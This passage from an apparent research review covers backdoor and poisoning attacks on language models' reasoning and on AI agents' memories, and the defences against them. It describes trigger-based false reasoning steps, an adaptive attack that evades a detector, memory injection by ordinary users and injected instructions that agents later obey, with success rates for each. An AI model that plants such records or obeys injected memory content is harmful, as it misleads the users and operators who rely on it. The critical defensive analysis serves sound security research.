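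On GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and LLaMA-2-13B, this cut the share of answers with BadChain's false step from over 80% to below 1%, with triggers that were not in the training data. About 1,000 examples were enough. On school maths problems, GPT-OSS's clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 91.7%. It raised false alarms on 1.0% of clean prompts, compared with 13.4% after the first stage alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean maths problems made GPT-OSS slightly more vulnerable, since its weights had no backdoor to remove.

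These results are much better than ICLShield's, but the two studies used different models, and Truong and Le do not compare the methods directly. Their method looks for out-of-place phrases and false steps. They leave open whether it would detect a trigger based on a topic or an intention, and ICLAttack's demonstrations contain no false steps.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, leave the model unchanged and inspect what it writes. For each token of the reasoning, they compare its probability given the full prompt, Q, with its probability given only the reasoning so far, P. A false step looks natural with the poisoned prompt but very unlikely without it. The running score is

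gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + log(Q/P) − 2)

and a response with a score above 8.5 counts as an attack. For example, a token with Q = 0.9 and P = 0.001 adds log 900 − 2 ≈ 4.8, so two such tokens in a row are enough. The score ignores the first ten tokens, which are hard to predict without the prompt in any case. ICLAttack's one-word answers would therefore never register.

The detector separated attacks from ordinary responses almost perfectly in two models with 8 billion weights, and less consistently in larger ones. Park and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and moves the false reasoning to the start, where the score ignores it. They argue that evading detection ruins the attack, and it often did. On common-sense questions with Qwen3-8B, the detector did no better than chance, but the attack's success fell by 87 points. But with Qwen3-32B, on questions that require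 several steps of reasoning, the altered attack was 2.8 points more successful than the original, and the detector caught only 25% of cases at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Ren and colleagues do not report testing ICLShield against attackers who adapt to it. *STAR*'s results suggest that a defense's success against a fixed attack is a poor predictor of its success against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

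### Clean data and control of the prompt

The defences differ most in what they require of the defender.

| Defence | Clean labelled data | Control of the prompt | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLShield | Yes | Yes | Token probabilities and internal vectors, or an open model as a substitute |
| Defensive demonstrations | Yes | Yes | None beyond ordinary use |
| Critical-CoT | For training only | No | Weights |
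| STAR | No | No | Token probabilities |

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the whole deployment, so no defender can add clean examples. Ren and colleagues consider shared prompt templates and AI agents, where an attacker supplies some of the examples but an honest operator assembles the prompt and can add clean ones.

Clean data for the exact task is not always available. Mo and colleagues tried demonstrations from a pool of 28 other tasks on a poisoned Llama-3-8B. These demonstrations cut the sentence trigger's success rate from 100% to 58%, but with the rare-word trigger they lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 72%. Asking the model to check its own first answer required no examples and cut the sentence trigger's success rate to 31%.

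Knowing that the data is clean is harder. Mo and colleagues count an example as clean if its label is correct, whether or not it contains a trigger. This definition is reasonable for defending against a backdoor in the weights, because an example with the trigger and a correct label may weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. But ICLAttack's poisoned reviews also have correct labels, so they would count as clean too. If some of them got into the pool, ICLShield's similarity rule would tend to select them, because poisoned examples are among the most similar to a poisoned prompt.

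## Poisoned examples in the memory of AI agents

To use ICLAttack, an attacker has to place poisoned demonstrations in a prompt that somebody else wrote or that the attacker controls. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out, may be easier to attack. Many agents choose their own demonstrations from a memory of earlier tasks, so anyone who can influence that memory may be able to supply examples without controlling the deployment.

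After a task, the agent stores a record (q, R), where q is the request and R is what the agent did about it, such as its reasoning, its code or the buttons it clicked. When a new request arrives, software retrieves the k records whose requests are most similar to it, usually by comparing their vectors. The model then receives

(q₁, R₁), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

which is the familiar list of demonstrations followed by a query. The new request and response may go into memory in turn. A mistake in one task can therefore become a demonstration in the next, which cannot happen when the demonstrations are fixed.

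### Retrieval and imitation

A poisoned record does nothing while it sits in memory. The software has to retrieve it, and then the model has to imitate it. If the attack cannot work without retrieval,

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(imitated | retrieved)

Suppose the software retrieves a poisoned record for 60% of the requests the attacker cares about, and the model imitates the record in half of those cases. The attack then succeeds on 30% of the requests (0.6 × 0.5). Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 50%. A defender can try to lower either rate, and the retrieval rate alone is a poor measure of the danger.

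### Three ways into the memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can write a few records into the agent's memory and get a trigger phrase into the user's request. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that direct access to the memory or the agent is an impractical assumption.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires much less access. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests, though the attack requires the agent to keep one memory for all its users. The attacker's requests lead the agent to confuse one patient or product with another, and the agent stores its own wrong response in that memory.

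In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker supplies a document. The agent reads it and runs the code inside, which creates a memory containing the attacker's records.

| | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemoryGraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Driving, question answering, hospital records | Shopping, question answering, hospital records | Data analysis |
| Models | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
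| Poisoned share of memory | 0.04% to 0.3% | Not stated, probably a fifth or more | 9.1% |
| Retrieval | 81.2% of requests | Not reported | 47.9% of retrieved records |
| Attack success | 62.6% | 76.8% | Not measured |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Down 0.74% | Down less than 2 points, but 10 on question answering | Not measured |

The retrieval figures are not comparable because Chen and colleagues counted a request only if every record retrieved for it was poisoned, while Srivastava and He counted individual records. MINJA's best-known figure, an "injection success rate" of 98.2%, is the share of the attacker's own requests that produced the intended wrong response, not a retrieval rate.

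The summary of *AgentPoison* also makes the attack look more effective than the results support. It reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval rate matches that figure. It also reports a poisoned share below 0.1%, but two of the hospital agent's roughly 700 records were poisoned, or about 0.3%.

### A trigger that fills the prompt

AgentPoison's trigger mainly affects which records the agent retrieves from memory. Chen and colleagues looked for phrases that move a request's vector far from those of ordinary requests, into a region where the only nearby records are the attacker's. Twenty poisoned records among 23,000 can then supply every demonstration in the prompt. In ICLAttack, by contrast, the prompt contains both poisoned and clean reviews.

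The poisoned records for the driving agent had correct outputs, because Chen and colleagues took situations in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger. This is clean-label poisoning of an agent's memory. When all the retrieved records were poisoned, the agent chose to stop 65% to 95% of the time. But every demonstration in such a prompt ends in a stop, so the model may have repeated the only answer it was shown, as Liu's models did after eight "cat" labels, without linking the trigger to stopping. Removing the trigger from the request while keeping the same records in the prompt would test this.

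Retrieval succeeded 81.2% of the time and the target action followed 59.4% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 48%, well below the reported 62.6% rate for the final outcome. An attack can affect that outcome even when only some of the retrieved records are poisoned. On question answering, the attacker wants a wrong or unhelpful answer, which the agent can also give by accident. In one test with Llama 3, the rates for the two steps multiply to 13%, but the reported success rate is 72.3%. The same agent got 52.5% of questions wrong with no attack, so ordinary mistakes may account for much of that success.

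### Correct records about the same patient

MINJA's success rate varied a lot between tasks, averaging 98.9% on the GPT-4o shopping agent but 57.0% when the aim was to make the hospital agent confuse two patients. On question answering, the attack also lowered accuracy by 10 points on questions the attacker had not targeted, probably because only about 3.2 of the five records retrieved for such a question were clean.

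Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless requests from other users. As these rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient task but barely changed on the shopping task, from 98.9% to 97.8%. However, none of the harmless requests in the main experiments mentioned the patient or product under attack, so the attacker's records did not compete with correct ones on the same subject.

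In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) put six correct records into a hospital agent's memory before the attack began, to compete with the poisoned ones. Two of the six were about the targeted patient.

| Model | Success, empty memory | Success, six correct records | Injection rate, empty memory | Injection rate, six correct records |
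|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% | 100% | 26.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% | 100% | 99.95% |

The two models seem to have resisted the attack at different steps. With GPT-4o-mini, the correct records pushed most of the poisoned ones out of the search results. With Llama, the poisoned records still appeared in the results, but the model followed the correct examples. This reading is tentative because the paper uses "injection" somewhat loosely. Retrieving ten records instead of three brought some of the poisoned ones back, and the attack's success rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama.

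The test covered only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact percentages mean little. But the direction of the effect is plausible, because correct examples compete with poisoned ones here much as they do in ICLShield. An agent that has handled many requests about a patient should be harder to fool about that patient than a new agent.

### A tenth of the memory and half of the results

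In MemoryGraft, the agent's memory held 100 ordinary records and ten poisoned ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks. Over 12 test requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were poisoned. Poisoned records therefore made up 48% of those retrieved, about five times their share of the memory.

Part of the reason is that the agent ran two searches, one for shared words and one for similar meaning, and used the results of both, so a poisoned record had to rank well in only one. The test requests also favoured the attack. Srivastava and He wrote them by hand, and several covered the same subjects as the poisoned records, such as checking a table's format or anonymizing data. The share would probably be lower over a wider range of requests.

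Srivastava and He state that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but their results cover only retrieval. They measured something close to the formula's first factor, and the second remains unknown. Getting the examples into memory also requires more than it seems to, because the agent must run whatever code it finds in a document. Such an agent already gives the attacker a great deal of power, with or without a memory.

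### Imitating an example or obeying an instruction

Retrieved text can mislead a model without containing any example. It might include an instruction that the model obeys or a false statement that the model accepts. Security researchers call such hidden instructions indirect prompt injection. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions will miss a poisoned example written as a plain record of a past task, because the record contains no instructions.

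The driving experiment in *AgentPoison* comes closest to testing imitation alone, because its records contain neither an instruction nor a wrong output. The question-answering and hospital records have altered outputs, so they more closely resemble the false steps in BadChain.

Each record in MINJA is a worked example, but its stored reasoning also makes a claim, for instance that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The model that later reads the record may be imitating the example or treating the claim as true, and MINJA does not separate these two effects. MemoryGraft does not isolate either effect, because its records are presented as past successes but read like advice, and it does not measure behaviour. A cleaner experiment would store the claim without the example in one memory and the example without the claim in another.

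### Obedience in agents of 2026

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey an attacker's instruction that has entered their memory. The agents worked through series of tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The instruction appeared only once, in the result of a tool call during the first task, so it could affect later tasks only through memory. In a second test, another model first reworded the instruction to suit each memory system. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna as percentages of all later tasks, except in the "obeyed" columns, which give percentages of the later tasks for which the agent retrieved the instruction.

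| Memory system | Retrieved | Obeyed | Overall | Retrieved, reworded | Obeyed, reworded | Overall, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 |

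Here the overall rate is the product of the retrieval and obedience rates. For A-MEM, 0.898 × 0.234 = 0.210. Before the rewording, the memory systems differed mostly in retrieval. The rewording mostly raised obedience, which nearly tripled in Letta while retrieval rose by only seven points.

The agent also has to store the instruction before it can retrieve it. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, kept some version of the original instruction in only 61% of runs. The other four systems kept it in almost all runs.

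An agent that obeys the instruction may store a record of doing so. That record demonstrates the behavior the attacker wants, and the agent may imitate it later. In A-MEM, 40% of retrievals containing the instruction included a copy that a later task had created or rewritten, and this rose to 63% after the rewording. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies may make the instruction look like established practice, but they did not separate this effect from obedience to the original text.

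A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the agents started with about 50 harmless conversations in memory and switched between areas of work, the reworded instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. Even so, agents using Memora obeyed it at least once in 45% of runs, because each run gave them many chances to do so. The attack also made agents with three of the five systems worse at recalling the harmless conversations.

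Three other models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, were also vulnerable, and they too were least vulnerable with Graphiti. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

However, more capable models are not necessarily safer. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) put false facts, preferences, instructions and notes about unfinished tasks into the memories of agents running ten different models. Without a defence, this changed the agents' behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy with a clean memory (97.1%) and also the highest rate of corrupted behaviour (66.9%). A model that uses its memory well may also follow false entries more reliably. Again, these cases test whether agents believe and obey what is in their memory more than whether they imitate examples.

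### Filters and what they cost

Some defences check requests before they reach the memory. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's requests, giving it either a description of the specific trick or a general instruction to look for anything risky.

| Agent | Attacks flagged, specific | Attacks flagged, general | False alarms, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, swapped patients | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
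| Hospital records, swapped medicines | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific description worked only on the trick it described. The general one caught more kinds of attack, but on the patient task it would also have blocked two thirds of harmless requests.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each new record a trust score and stored only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score, so checking the score again at retrieval would have removed none of them. Part of the score came from comparing the agent's answers with the correct answers, which a working hospital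 would not have.

Gao and colleagues found that filters that judge one record at a time suppress a single harmful record fairly well, but often miss attacks that spread their content over several harmless-looking records or take effect only in a particular situation. Clean-label examples should be at least as hard to catch, because none of them contains anything false.

A defender can also rephrase the user's request before the agent searches its memory. This cut AgentPoison's success on the hospital agent to 17%, from between 54% and 69% in the main tests, with no visible loss of accuracy. The attack still succeeded 50% of the time on the driving agent and 62% on the question-answering agent.

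### Signed records and separate memories

A provenance check verifies where a record came from. Srivastava and He propose that the agent use a secret key to sign each record it creates after a successful task, and ignore any record without a valid signature. This should stop records that arrive through a document. It would do less against MINJA, in which the agent itself writes the poisoned record and could well sign it. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a record's content is correct. Srivastava and He did not test the idea or measure its overhead.

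Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA's usual route, because the attacker's records would never reach other users. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but they did not test this. Many agents share a memory so that users can benefit from one another's experience. Separate memories would remove that benefit, and none of these experiments measured how much accuracy would be lost. Separate memories would also not protect against a poisoned document that the victim's own agent reads, as in *MemoryDojo*.

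*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. MINJA, for example, succeeded more often when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. Agents could store and retrieve less to reduce the risk, but they might then do worse on long tasks. The paper also finds that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory only partly.

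### Attacks outside the laboratory

AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft are demonstrations by researchers. So is MemoryTrap, which compromised the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A Cisco researcher described it in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). A single poisoned entry could spread between sessions and users, but the flaw has since been fixed.

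There is less evidence of real attacks. As signs that the risk is practical, Yang and colleagues cite 2026 threat reports from Microsoft, on manipulating AI memory for profit, and from the security company Socket, on malicious software packages. Neither citation shows that an agent imitated a planted example. In November 2026, O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* presented memory poisoning as a risk that researchers were warning about.
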